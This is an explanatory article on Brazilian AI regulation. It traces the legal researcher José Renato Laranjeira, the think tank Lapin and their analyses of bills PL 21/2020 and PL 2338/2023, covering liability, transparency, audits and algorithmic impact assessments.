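# José Renato Laranjeira and Lapin on AI regulation in Brazil

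## Laranjeira, Lapin and Brazil's two AI bills

José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira is a Brazilian legal researcher who works on AI regulation. He co-founded the Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet (Lapin), a think tank in Brasília that analyses bills on digital technology and argues for changes to them. Brazil's Congress has worked on two main AI bills (*projetos de lei*, or PLs) since 2020. The first, PL 21/2020, consists mostly of general principles and passed the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in September 2021. The second, PL 2338/2023, comes from the Senate. It would give rights to people affected by AI systems and set duties that increase with a system's risk. Laranjeira and his colleagues at Lapin criticised the first bill and support the second, though they want it to be stricter. Neither bill had become law by early December 2026.

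### Laranjeira's career

Laranjeira earned his first law degree at the University of Brasília in 2017 and returned there from 2020 to 2022 for a master's in law on AI regulation. The dates come from the University of Bonn's *José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira* (2025), his CV as of November 2025. Between the two degrees he interned at UNESCO's Brasília office and then spent the last months of 2019 as a visiting researcher at the federal ministry of science and technology. He was a director of Lapin from August 2019 to October 2021.

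He left that post for Germany on a German Chancellor Fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation that ran until February 2023. His research was on the European Union's AI Act, then under negotiation. According to his OECD.AI biography, *Jose Renato*, he studied the Act's provisions on transparency and sustainability as a visiting researcher at the European Parliament. He was there from March to May 2022. That year, a Brazilian Senate commission was drafting what became PL 2338/2023.

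Laranjeira has been a doctoral candidate at the University of Bonn's Sustainable AI Lab since December 2023, studying the environmental harms of AI and its effects on Indigenous communities in Brazil. He advised Brazil's 2024 G20 presidency as a UNESCO consultant and joined an OECD expert group on AI computing and climate in November 2024. He has sat on the federal government's Central Committee for Data Governance since January 2023, while also criticising federal bills from outside the government.

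Laranjeira now sits on Lapin's board of advisers. His CV, the OECD.AI biography and the Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira* all call him a co-founder. Lapin's founding date is less certain. His CV dates his role as co-founder from August 2019, but Souto Maior and Moraes (2018) had already listed Lapin as their organisation in *Autoridades de Proteção de Dados Pessoais*, a workshop proposal for Brazil's national internet forum. They named several other Lapin members but not Laranjeira. Lapin may have started as a loose group of researchers and become a formal organisation in 2019, or he may only have joined it then.

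Thiago Moraes, one of the two proposers, later became a regular co-author of Laranjeira's. They wrote *Promoting irresponsible AI* (2022), an essay on PL 21/2020 and the only one of the CV's selected publications that deals with a Brazilian AI bill. Laranjeira usually writes with co-authors, which limits what anyone can attribute to him alone.

### Lapin and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede

Lapin is a non-profit association. In August 2023 it asked to vote in the elections of the CGI.br, the committee in which government, business, researchers and civil society groups jointly steer Brazilian internet policy. Cynthia Picolo signed the request, *Carta de interesse em participar das eleições do CGI.br*, as executive director. She described Lapin as a multidisciplinary centre that supports the regulation of digital technology through research, public education and work with other organisations.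 She also said it deals with all three branches of government at federal, state and municipal level. Lapin says its work covers Brazil and the rest of Latin America.

Less is known about Lapin's funding. *Laboratory for Public Policy and the Internet*, an April 2025 entry in the Datasphere's directory, has a heading for funders but names none and only links to Lapin's site. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party, and the Brazilian journalism outlet O Joio e O Trigo were partners in a Lapin seminar on AI and the environment. Event partners do not necessarily fund the organisation, so this does not establish who pays for Lapin's work on the AI bills.

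Lapin's main tool in Congress is the technical note, a written analysis that goes through a bill article by article and proposes new wording. Other groups use technical notes too. Bruno Bioni of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil spoke about PL 21/2020 at a hearing of the Chamber's science and technology committee. The organisation then followed up with its *Nota Técnica* (2021), which ends with a table of suggested wording that a legislator could copy into an amendment.

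Lapin's most important text of this kind is its August 2023 analysis of PL 2338/2023 (Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira, 2023), called the "2023 technical note" in the sections that follow. Cynthia Picolo Gonzaga de Azevedo, Gabriela Buarque and Laranjeira, who is cited as Pereira, wrote it for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a coalition of Brazilian digital rights organisations to which Lapin belongs, and with the coalition's support. Two reviewers from another organisation, Me Representa, checked it. The CDR had published a letter in favour of the bill in June 2023, so the three were writing as supporters who wanted amendments.

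Many of their amendments are small, and later sections cover the large ones. Article 2 of the bill listed ten foundations for the use of AI in Brazil, and they proposed an eleventh, the protection of children, older people, people with disabilities and other vulnerable groups. Article 3 required human participation in the "cycle" of AI, which they changed to "life cycle" to match the wording later in the article. They also proposed deleting a principle on the traceability of AI decisions because they thought that readers might confuse it with the separate debate over tracing people's communications, and that the principle of transparency already covered it.

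Lapin also writes for companies. *Avaliação de Impacto Algorítmico para a proteção dos direitos fundamentais* (Lemos, Buarque and colleagues, 2023) sets out eight steps for an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of an AI system's likely effects on rights and of the measures taken to reduce harm. The guide draws on the British data protection authority, a Dutch public-private platform and a programme supported by Facebook, and it shows how its steps fit the stages that the Senate's commission had proposed a few weeks before. Laranjeira and Picolo reviewed the guide, but five other people wrote it.

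More recently Lapin has turned to data centres. At the seminar with the Böll Foundation, five Lapin researchers presented a study of six companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Laranjeira moderated a panel on the environmental effects of AI. LAPIN's *I Seminário "Inteligência Artificial, Meio Ambiente e Justiça Socioambiental"* (2026) records that Bianca Kremer, a member of the CGI.br, suggested there that the study could serve as a starting point for the committee's discussions.

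### How a bill passes through Congress

Brazil's Congress has two houses, the Chamber of Deputies with 513 members and the Senate with 81. A deputy's bill starts in the Chamber and a senator's in the Senate. Committees normally examine a bill first. One member, the rapporteur, writes a report on it, often including a substitute text (*substitutivo*), a full replacement draft that the house then votes on. The Chamber can vote to treat a bill as urgent, which shortens the committee stage or takes the bill straight to the floor.

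The second house then reviews what the first has passed, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the second house approves the text without changes, the bill goes to the president for signature. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova ajuste fiscal sem alterações; projeto segue para sanção presidencial* is a report of one such case.
- If it rejects the bill, the bill is dead.
- If it amends the bill, the text returns to the first house, which can accept or refuse the amendments but cannot write new ones.

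The president may sign the approved bill or veto all or part of it, and Congress can override a veto by an absolute majority in each house.

The house where a bill began therefore has the last word on its content. PL 21/2020 began in the Chamber, so the deputies could have rejected anything the Senate added. The Senate has the final say on PL 2338/2023 because that bill began there.

### The two bills from 2020 to 2026

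PL 21/2020, written by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, dates from 4 February 2020. The deputy Luísa Canziani was its rapporteur, and the Chamber passed her substitute text under the urgency procedure on 29 September 2021. Azevedo and colleagues complain that it did so without broad public participation. Bioni did take part in a committee hearing, so their complaint is best read as one about speed and breadth. Critics also objected that the text had few enforceable duties and no working system of oversight.

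On 17 February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a Commission of Jurists (CJSUBIA) to draft a substitute for three bills of AI principles: PL 5051/2019, PL 872/2021 and PL 21/2020, which the Chamber had sent to the Senate. The commission had 18 members. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Souto Maior and Moraes had listed Mendes as a speaker for their Lapin workshop in 2018. The commission held public hearings and a seminar with foreign experts. It also took written contributions from the public and asked the Senate's legislative advisers to consolidate them, which they did in the Senado Federal's *Nota Informativa* (2022).

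The commission published its report and draft law on 6 December 2022. The draft included a risk-assessment mechanism that PL 21/2020 lacked. As Lemos and colleagues describe it, a supplier must carry out a preliminary assessment and classify its system by risk before the system goes on the market. The regulator may reclassify it. High-risk systems must also undergo a full algorithmic impact assessment by people able to work independently. A supplier whose preliminary assessment is fraudulent, incomplete or untrue can face penalties.

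The commission had written its draft as a substitute for existing bills, but Pacheco filed it as a new one, PL 2338/2023, in early May 2023. Intentionally or not, this gave the final say to the Senate instead of the Chamber. Azevedo and colleagues date the filing to 6 May, but that was a Saturday, so the true date is probably a few days earlier. Senator Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur, Lapin published its note in August 2023, and the Senate passed a revised text in December 2024. PL 21/2020 never passed the Senate.

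In 2025 the Chamber sent PL 2338/2023 to a special committee, with Canziani, the rapporteur of the 2021 text, as chair and the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The bill has been there since, and the vote was postponed repeatedly through 2026. In June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Motta also wanted an agreement with the Senate first. That is sensible under the rules of procedure, because without an agreement the Chamber could spend months rewriting the bill only for the senators to restore their own version.

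By July the vote had been delayed until after the October general election. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) focused on the effect on companies, which had no general AI law to plan around but had to meet the electoral court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign. Senado Notícias, the Senate's news service, reported in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) that on 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, by then with 37 other proposals attached. Congress was also considering narrower AI bills, including PL 846/2026 on the government's own use of the technology.

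PL 2338/2023 was still at its Chamber stage eleven days after the presidential runoff of 25 October, when Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, wrote about a clause that would make AI developers pay copyright holders. In December the deputies finished voting on a separate bill about competition in digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. There is no sign of a vote on the AI bill.

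The present legislature ends on 31 January 2027. Under the Chamber's standing rules, a bill from the Senate carries over to the next legislature, but a special committee ends with the current one. If the deputies do not vote before that date, their successors will have to decide who will examine the Senate's text.

### Three positions

The debate over these bills has three main positions. Supporters of PL 21/2020 want a law of general principles. The Senate chose a risk-based law, with some rights for everyone an AI system affects and heavier duties for high-risk systems. Lapin wants a stricter, rights-based version of the Senate's law. The last two positions are closer than they appear, since Azevedo and colleagues praise PL 2338/2023 for trying to reconcile risk management with fundamental rights and say nobody should treat it as a rival to the earlier bills. In 2023, they thought the bill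 still needed work on facial recognition, public security, excessive risks and the choice of regulator.

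## General principles or enforceable duties and liability

### The case for PL 21/2020

Supporters of PL 21/2020 argued that a law on a fast-changing technology should state principles and leave the details to others. Most of the private-sector bodies that wrote to the Commission of Jurists in 2022 took this view, according to the Senado Federal's digest of 102 submissions. The software association Abes supported aiming for a law of principles. Abinc, which represents the connected-devices industry, asked for "a statute that establishes the general principles". The banking and insurance associations also praised the approach.

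One advantage of broad principles is that they do not become outdated. The IAB, a Brazilian lawyers' institute, warned in an opinion on the July 2024 draft of PL 2338/2023 that rules based on technological standards soon become obsolete, and it preferred to regulate uses of AI through general principles. But the IAB also wanted quick enforcement and guarantees for users, so its opinion supports only part of the case for PL 21/2020.

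Other Brazilian laws already apply to AI. Abranet, an association of internet companies, warned that a new statute could duplicate or contradict the country's internet and data protection laws. Abes wanted the AI law to cover only what existing laws miss. PL 21/2020 suited both. Its text, as published by Câmara dos Deputados (2023), lists harmony with five existing laws, including the Consumer Code, among its foundations.

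Sector regulators could then set out how the principles apply in their fields. A credit model and a diagnostic tool fail in different ways, and the central bank knows far more about credit than a general AI regulator would. This argument had support outside industry. *Contribuição conjunta à Comissão de Juristas sobre a proposta de regulamentação* (2022), a joint submission from the research centres IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP, called for rules suited to health, education and work, although it objected to much of the bill.

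Finally, enforceable duties could be expensive for a small industry. A start-up may have to pay for lawyers and assessments before it has any revenue, while a large foreign company can spread the same costs over many customers. Brasscom, which represents technology companies, wanted a narrow definition of AI to avoid excessive regulation. Abes praised the Chamber for leaving simple automation out of the bill, since otherwise the law might cover even spreadsheet formulas. The bill also protected the freedom of business models that did not conflict with its other provisions. The claim that early duties would deter Brazilian companies is a prediction, and Brazil has had no general AI law to test it against.

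### Lapin's objections

Azevedo and colleagues write that critics faulted PL 21/2020 for lacking duties, oversight and a workable way for people to exercise their rights. They add that the bill did not even require an algorithmic impact assessment or aim to eliminate discriminatory or excessively dangerous uses of AI. Someone refused a loan by an AI system could have appealed to the bill's principle of non-discrimination, but the bill did not specify what the lender had to tell them or which authority could make the lender answer.

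Lapin had already criticised the bill in a September 2021 technical note on the substitute text that the Chamber passed. Azevedo and colleagues cite the note to argue that the right liability rule depends on the case, because people use AI in different ways. They credit it to Lapin and name no individual authors. Laranjeira was a director of Lapin at the time but may not have signed the note, so it is evidence only of Lapin's position.

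Lapin's director Cynthia Picolo sent the commission another submission on 30 June 2022, this time for the CDR and its 51 member organisations. In it, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) criticised the bill's hurried passage and its definition of AI, which relied on a vague ability to "perceive" and "interpret" the outside world. It also doubted that principles would achieve much without effective mechanisms.

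The CDR did, however, ask the commission to keep the bill's protection of competition and its permission to train AI on copyrighted texts and databases, and to extend that permission to other works, such as images. A year later Azevedo and colleagues, writing for the same coalition, were more cautious about copyright. They worried about generative systems that profit from protected works and asked for a payment exemption for non-profit research.

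Academic critics made similar complaints about enforcement. A research centre at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, objected that the bill set no penalties. A law research group at Mackenzie university noted that the bill did not define which bodies could regulate or police AI. This seriously weakens the supporters' case, because their plan depends on regulators turning principles into rules. The central bank could do this for credit, but hiring has no comparable regulator. A law can leave technical details for later and still name an authority, give it powers and set penalties.

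Lapin's complaint about public participation is weaker as an argument against the bill's content. Azevedo and colleagues also criticise the Commission of Jurists for its lack of regional representation and racial diversity, but they still support the bill it produced. The Senate later consulted more widely. In a supplementary report, Senator Eduardo Gomes counts twelve hearings by early July 2024 and mentions another in September.

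### Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Brazilian law has two basic rules on compensation. Under fault-based liability, the injured person must prove that the defendant was careless or acted wrongly on purpose. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay for harm it caused even if it was not at fault.

Article 927 of the Civil Code ordinarily requires fault for liability, but its general risk clause makes liability strict where another law provides for it or where the defendant's normal activity by its nature creates risks to other people's rights.

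PL 21/2020 favoured fault-based liability. Under the guideline in its article 6, VI, public authorities that later wrote rules on AI liability were to start from fault, unless a law provided otherwise, and consider each company's actual part in the harm. They also had to consider how companies could show compliance through "reasonable efforts" in line with international standards and best market practice. This approach would appeal to developers because they would know how to avoid liability and would not pay for failures that no reasonable effort could have prevented.

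Azevedo and colleagues object that this wrongly puts the burden of proof on the victim, who would have to show what the company did wrong, although AI systems often behave unpredictably and even their developers may struggle to understand them. The CDR had warned in 2022 that directors whose software took part in anticompetitive conduct, such as price-fixing, could plead that they had neither ordered it nor known about it. IP.rec and CEPI FGV went further and rejected fault-based liability for AI in all circumstances.

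Azevedo and colleagues also complain that the guideline sidelined the general risk clause. They probably overstate this. The exception for other laws could have preserved both that clause and the Consumer Code, although courts would have had to decide whether a later rule written for AI displaced them.

Article 27 of PL 2338/2023 as filed instead sets liability rules for suppliers, which develop AI systems to market or provide them, and operators, which use them. Either must fully repair the harm it causes, however autonomous the system is. For high-risk and excessive-risk systems, liability is strict, and each company is responsible "to the extent of its participation" in the harm. For all other systems, the bill presumes fault, so the company must pay unless it proves that it was not careless or incompetent.

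Azevedo and colleagues call this an advance, because liability rises with risk and victims no longer have to prove fault. But they doubt it goes far enough. Presumed fault is still fault, and it would apply to every system outside the high-risk and excessive-risk categories, so fault would remain the general rule. Many lawsuits would then depend on how the system is classified. They also fear that victims would have to work out how much each company contributed to the harm, which is especially hard when several have built and adapted one system. On these points they cite an earlier article that Buarque wrote alone, so the argument probably comes more from her than from Laranjeira.

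### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, Ana, who is self-employed, applies for a business loan. A supplier's AI system gives her a wrong credit score. The lender, which is the operator, relies on the score and ignores the correction she sends. Ana loses a contract worth R$10,000. The supplier caused 70% of the loss and the lender 30%. For this example, she does not count as a consumer because the loan was for her business.

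The table applies if Ana can prove her loss and that the wrong score caused it. Under the Civil Code, parties that jointly cause a harm are normally each liable for all of it.

| Rule | What else Ana must prove | What she can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Rules following art. 6, VI of PL 21/2020 | The fault of each company | R$7,000 from the supplier and R$3,000 from the lender, but nothing from a company whose fault she cannot prove |
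| Civil Code, ordinary fault rule | The fault of each company | R$10,000 from either, if the court holds them jointly liable |
| Civil Code, general risk clause | That credit scoring is risky by nature | R$10,000 from either, if the court holds them jointly liable |
| Art. 27 as filed, high-risk system | Probably each company's share, but not fault | R$7,000 from the supplier and R$3,000 from the lender |
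| Art. 27 as filed, any other system | Nothing more, but a company can escape by disproving fault | Probably R$10,000 from either company that fails to disprove fault |

Credit scoring is on the bill's high-risk list, so the fourth row would apply to Ana. She would not need to prove fault, which is a large gain over PL 21/2020. But if the supplier went bankrupt, she would lose R$7,000. Under joint liability she could collect the full R$10,000 from the lender, and the lender would have to pursue the supplier.

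The words about each company's participation appear only in the rule for high-risk and excessive-risk systems. On a literal reading, a victim of a less risky system could therefore have a better chance of collecting full compensation from one defendant. The jurists can hardly have intended this, and a court might read the article differently, but the wording supports Laranjeira and Lapin's worry.

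Their objection applies to fewer cases than they suggest. If Ana had wanted the loan for her household, she would probably have been a consumer. Article 29 of the jurists' draft left such cases to the Consumer Code, which makes companies liable for defective products regardless of fault. The dispute over article 27 therefore matters most for people outside consumer relationships, such as job applicants and the self-employed. Azevedo and colleagues do not discuss this in their chapter on liability.

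### The European model

The scheme in article 27 resembles one the European Parliament proposed in a May 2022 resolution, and Azevedo and colleagues ask whether it suits Brazil. The Parliament wanted strict liability for high-risk systems and presumed fault for the rest. It also wanted compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, which article 27 leaves out. This omission matters because strict liability is of little use against a company that cannot pay.

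Brazil's general risk clause is another reason for caution, because a judge can apply it to any inherently risky activity, whether or not that activity is on a list. Azevedo and colleagues therefore question whether Brazil needed to change its liability law at all, especially after so little debate.

In this case they fear an imported rule that could leave Brazilian victims with less protection than they already have, but they do not oppose foreign models in general. They count closer alignment with international discussions among the strengths of PL 2338/2023, and in 2022 the CDR cited European and Japanese copyright law with approval.

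In the jurists' defense, Mulholland (2026) argues in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* that their scheme was meant to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. A company that knows it faces strict liability has a reason to assess risks and document its decisions before anything goes wrong. The general risk clause gives a weaker incentive, because a company may not learn that the clause applies until a judge decides the case.

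### What the Senate approved

The Senate dropped the two-tier scheme from the text it passed in December 2024. Mulholland, a civil law professor at PUC-Rio, quotes the new rules:

- Article 35 leaves harm in consumer relationships to the Consumer Code.
- Article 36 leaves other harm to the Civil Code and special laws. In choosing between fault and strict liability, the court must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk, and whether the parties already fall under a liability regime of their own.
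- Article 37 requires the judge to reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position to prove the case, or when the way the system works makes proof excessively hard.

Articles 38 and 39 preserve liability under special laws and during regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules. IP.rec and CEPI FGV had suggested in 2022 that test versions developed in a sandbox might escape the Consumer Code's strict liability. Article 38 is meant to prevent such gaps.

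Ana's position under this text is less certain but not clearly worse. She would have to persuade the judge that the risk of credit scoring justifies strict liability. If she succeeded, she could probably claim the full R$10,000 from either company, because the new articles do not limit each one to its share. Article 37 could also help her prove that the score caused her loss, whereas Article 27 reversed the burden of proof only on fault.

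Mulholland nevertheless calls the change a setback. Judges will have to develop the rules case by case, and she expects their decisions to be inconsistent and to favour victims who can afford technical experts. She also regrets the loss of proportional liability, because it at least recognised that many parties contribute to an AI system. Azevedo and colleagues saw proportional liability as an obstacle for victims. Their argument is stronger, because companies can work out each one's share of the compensation more easily than a victim can.

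Mulholland describes a São Paulo case that courts had to handle without special rules for AI. A professional announcer sued over an advertisement, alleging that it used his voice without permission. The first judge dismissed the claim because an AI tool had generated the voice. In October 2024 the appeal court annulled that decision and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. Mulholland thinks the case confirms that Brazil needs specific rules. It also shows that courts could correct the mistake under existing law, though only after an appeal.

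The argument for the Senate's choice is that it keeps Brazilian liability law unified. Mulholland herself quotes two civil lawyers, Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who argue that new technological questions do not necessarily need new legal solutions. The choice is also consistent with Abes and Abranet's 2022 requests to avoid duplicating existing law.

Mulholland suspects that the change serves companies opposed to stricter liability. That may be so, but the text alone does not prove it. Lapin had also questioned the need for a new liability rule, and the Senate's version removes the general presumption in favour of a fault-based regime and the division into shares, both of which Lapin disliked. It does not adopt Lapin's proposal to presume that individuals are vulnerable when they face automated decisions. Under article 37, the judge must still find that the victim is in a weak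 position or that proof is too hard.

The Chamber could still change all of this, but its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, does not appear to have published a draft on liability. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) lists a clause on technological neutrality with a "safe harbor" mechanism among the proposals from the Chamber's 2025 hearings. A safe harbor normally protects companies that meet certain conditions. If those conditions amounted to following best market practice, the clause would restore much of the protection that companies had under article 6, VI of PL 21/2020.

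## Transparency, audits and an independent regulator

### Laranjeira's dissertation

Laranjeira's fullest statement under his own name is *Openness doesn't hurt* (Laranjeira de Pereira, 2022), the master's dissertation he defended in Brasília in August 2022. In it, he asks whether the theory of responsive regulation could help Brazil make machine-learning systems more transparent by enforcing its data protection law, the LGPD. Machine-learning systems are AI systems that find patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. He chose the LGPD because it was already in force and binds both companies and public bodies, while PL 21/2020 was still a bill.

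He gives technical and commercial reasons why outsiders cannot see how these systems work. A deep-learning model can be so complex that its own developers cannot explain a result, and large platforms link many algorithms that different teams revise for different purposes. Companies invoke trade secrets, or warn that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. He suspects that complexity is also a convenient excuse, since a company can hardly be blamed for failing to explain what experts do not understand. In one of his examples, a Brazilian labour case, a driver sued Uber for recognition as an employee. The court ordered an audit of the company's algorithm to see how far it controlled the driver's work, although Uber objected that this would expose trade secrets. The decision was not yet final when he wrote.

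Publishing the code would often not help. It would not reveal a model's carbon footprint or how far a social network had spread a hateful post. The news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, without needing its code. It studied the scores the program had given people. Disclosure can even make things worse if a company releases so much material that nobody can find what matters.

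Laranjeira de Pereira therefore argues for qualified transparency, a term he takes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. It means limited disclosure that gives a particular recipient what they need to understand a system and act on it, while respecting other interests such as privacy and trade secrets. He suggests six questions for deciding what to disclose:

- Who will receive the information?
- Do they need an audit or an explanation, and in technical or plain language?
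- What do they want it for?
- Which information would serve that purpose?
- What kind of system is it?
- How risky is it?

Someone refused a loan may need a counterfactual explanation, which describes what change in their circumstances would have led to a different result. A regulator looking for racial bias needs data on many applicants. The questions are a practical way to tell these cases apart, but the regulator still has to decide what happens when an applicant's need for an explanation conflicts with a lender's trade secret.

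The LGPD already gives the ANPD, the data protection authority, some power to audit automated systems. Under article 20, people can ask for the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision. A company may withhold trade secrets, but the ANPD may then audit the system for discrimination. Laranjeira de Pereira reads the law's general principle of transparency as requiring companies to provide whatever people need to exercise their rights, even if a human took part in the decision. This reading is generous, because article 20 grants a review only of decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and a court could limit the duty to explain in the same way.

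### Persuasion first, then sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory of responsive regulation in a 1992 book. In this theory, a regulator begins with advice and dialogue. If a company does not cooperate, the regulator sends a warning, then imposes fines, and may finally revoke the company's licence. It reduces the pressure when the company improves. Companies take the advice seriously because they know penalties could follow. Fines alone are a weak threat in Brazil, where a federal audit found that offenders paid only 6.03% of the fines imposed between 2011 and 2014.

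The LGPD partly fits this model. The ANPD can issue warnings, publicise violations and fine a company up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per violation. It can also suspend or prohibit data processing, but only after imposing a lighter penalty. This restriction is a drawback in an emergency. Laranjeira de Pereira accepts the view of the later theorists Robert Baldwin and Martin Cave that a regulator should sometimes skip the early steps when the danger is grave.

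He describes how the ANPD could apply the theory to a credit bureau. The ANPD would ask the bureau for a transparency plan with regular reports, measures against bias and a website where consumers could get counterfactual explanations. Researchers, civil society groups and affected people could comment on the plan. Once the ANPD approved the plan, the bureau would have to follow it or face penalties. If the bureau had written the plan in bad faith to hide information, the ANPD could punish it and carry out its own audit.

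He concludes that this flexible approach suits machine learning better than a detailed rulebook, which would soon be out of date and could not anticipate what each recipient needs to know. He also rejects pure self-regulation as too weak. His argument is theoretical, since the ANPD had not yet imposed any sanctions under the LGPD when he wrote.

The main practical problem is a shortage of staff. The ANPD had 71 people to oversee data processing throughout Brazil, while Germany's federal authority had 270 in 2019 to supervise only federal bodies and telecommunications companies. Negotiating a separate plan with each company takes far more work than publishing one rule. Laranjeira de Pereira hopes that researchers and civil society groups can share the work, but he reports that the ANPD admitted no civil society representatives to a 2021 consultation on data protection impact assessments.

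### Information for people who never chose the system

Azevedo and colleagues included several of these ideas in their 2023 proposals for PL 2338/2023. Their chapter on transparency cites the dissertation for the argument that developers use complexity to avoid responsibility, and calls for qualified transparency. The joint text shows Laranjeira's influence but relies more on fixed duties than the dissertation does. The two approaches are compatible if the law sets a minimum and the regulator works out the rest.

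Article 7 of the bill as filed gave affected people a right to information before they contracted or used an AI system. Azevedo and colleagues point out that this could exclude people who never chose the system. Examples include pedestrians scanned by facial recognition cameras in the street and loan applicants assessed by a bank's credit model. Their version adds a right to information whenever people interact with a system or it processes their personal data.

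This fixes a serious gap but may leave a smaller one. For example, a program could use anonymised data to decide which neighbourhoods get fewer health visits. The residents would never interact with it, and it would process no personal data about them. The dissertation had warned that data protection law misses this kind of harm to groups.

The three authors also want to prevent "opacity through transparency", in which a company technically complies with the law by giving people more information than they can read. Their draft does little to prevent this. The draft requires accessible language and adds a right to brief information about risks, but it also extends article 7 to any other information that people need to exercise their rights or obtain compensation. A cautious company would probably respond with a longer notice. A better rule would require a short summary and let people ask for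 the details. Azevedo and colleagues suggest something similar in their commentary, especially for high-risk systems, but leave it out of their wording for article 7.

### Audits and trade secrets

Individual explanations cannot reveal every problem. A rejected job applicant can learn why a system gave them a low score without finding out that it gives low scores to most Black applicants. The filed bill listed auditability among its principles but barely developed the idea. Azevedo and colleagues describe three kinds of audit:

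- A governance audit examines how an organisation runs its system, for example by checking internal documents to see whether humans really review its decisions.
- A model audit examines the system itself, including any racial bias in its training data.
- An output audit examines the results and how accurate they are.

They want outside researchers to take part because company insiders have their own interests and outsiders have often found problems first. For example, users noticed that Twitter's image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over Black people, and independent researchers later confirmed it.

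Their amendments to article 32 would let the regulator audit systems itself, order a company to pay for an independent audit, and accredit research institutions to see audit data. The accreditation criteria would go through public consultation. The commentary also mentions civil society organisations, but the proposed accreditation clause covers only research institutions. A group such as Lapin, which does both research and advocacy, might have to argue that it qualifies.

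The most controversial proposal would let the regulator audit a system "independently of industrial secrecy". A later paragraph of the same draft limits this power. Auditors may not demand access that would violate trade secrets or data protection, unless the regulator strictly needs it to check compliance and has a well-founded suspicion that someone has broken the law. The regulator and accredited institutions must also keep what they learn confidential.

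A regulator would need a reason to ask for a lender's full model, such as an output audit showing that the lender rejected Black applicants far more often than white applicants with similar finances. Accredited researchers could not use the exception, because it applies only to the regulator.

This compromise is reasonable and would not end trade secrets, but it has two weaknesses. The draft does not specify who decides whether a suspicion is well founded, so companies would probably take the question to court. Some violations can also be detected only with the protected information, so the regulator would need the evidence before it could ask for it. Article 20 of the LGPD is more favourable to the regulator here, because a company's refusal to disclose is enough to allow an audit for discrimination. Lapin's text should have made clear that it left this power intact.

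### A city's dengue system

The filed bill divided companies and public bodies into suppliers and operators. Azevedo and colleagues propose three roles instead. A developer builds the system, including choosing its data and training the model. A supplier makes it available for others to operate, whether paid or free. A deployer (*aplicador*) puts it into operation for a particular purpose. The change matters most when one company trains a model, a second sells it and a third uses it, because the filed bill had no separate role for the first.

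In their own, simpler example, a municipal department, presumably the health department, builds a machine-learning system to process data on people with dengue. The department is both developer and deployer, and any assessment of its responsibility would consider both roles. It would also become a supplier if it let a neighbouring city use the system.

Azevedo and colleagues also propose that public bodies publish ten kinds of information about their AI systems online, without waiting for requests. They base this proposal on the constitutional principle of publicity and Brazil's access to information law. The details in the right-hand column are illustrative.

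| Required information | What the department might publish |
|---|---|
| Description of the system | Its technique and logic, and the data it uses, such as symptoms, test results and addresses |
| Potential risks | Missed outbreaks in districts with few clinics |
| Supplier | None, because the department built the system |
| Public body using it | The department |
| Method of acquisition and cost | In-house development and what it cost |
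| Who can access the personal data | The department, the state health authority and a hosting company |
| Impact assessment, if the system is high-risk | The assessment, because the bill lists health applications as high-risk |
| Energy use | The total since work on the system began |
| Ways to challenge its use | A contact point and a procedure for human review |
| Information that other laws require | Disclosures under the LGPD and the access to information law |

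Residents could use this to ask why the system had overlooked their district, and other cities could learn from it. Most entries would take little work, but a small city might need help with the impact assessment, which would take much more.

Azevedo and colleagues propose that the city disclose the system's input and output variables and the type of algorithm, even if it bought a system protected by trade secrets. Outside experts would audit the system periodically, and the city would publish their reports.

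The list's main flaw is that it has no minimum risk threshold. Only the impact assessment depends on risk, so a department would have to publish the other nine items even for an AI spam filter. This conflicts with the dissertation, which accepts that a harmless system may not need a complex explanation. An exemption for routine office software would fix this flaw.

### Lapin's guide to impact assessments

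An organisation carries out an algorithmic impact assessment internally, ideally before a system can harm anyone. For Lapin's 2023 guide, which Laranjeira only reviewed, Lemos and colleagues read publications by governments, international organisations, academics and civil society groups, and adapted existing models. One of these models was Open Loop, a Facebook-backed programme that had tested rules for impact assessments with ten European organisations.

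Their eight steps are:

1. Describe the system, its purpose, data, logic and benefits.
2. Check that its purpose is legal.
3. Decide whether outsiders should take part.
4. Identify and evaluate the risks.
5. Choose safeguards.
6. Judge whether the results are proportionate to the purpose.
7. Examine the remaining risks, and consult the supervisory authority if they are still high.
8. Document the assessment and consider publishing it.

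The third step comes from data protection practice. Lemos and colleagues include it because some systems, such as facial recognition and online content moderation, affect society as a whole. For the dengue system, the city could consult doctors and residents of the districts with the most cases. The fourth step follows Open Loop and covers any negative effect on people, while the other models cover only effects on their rights and interests.

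Lemos and colleagues match their steps to the four stages in the Commission of Jurists' draft: preparation, understanding risks, reducing them and monitoring. The first three match well. They link monitoring to their eighth step, but publishing a document does not reveal new errors after a system has changed. The jurists' draft also made assessments public, while under the guide organisations need only consider releasing a summary. This is understandable in a guide meant to persuade companies to adopt assessments voluntarily, but a law should require assessments to be published.

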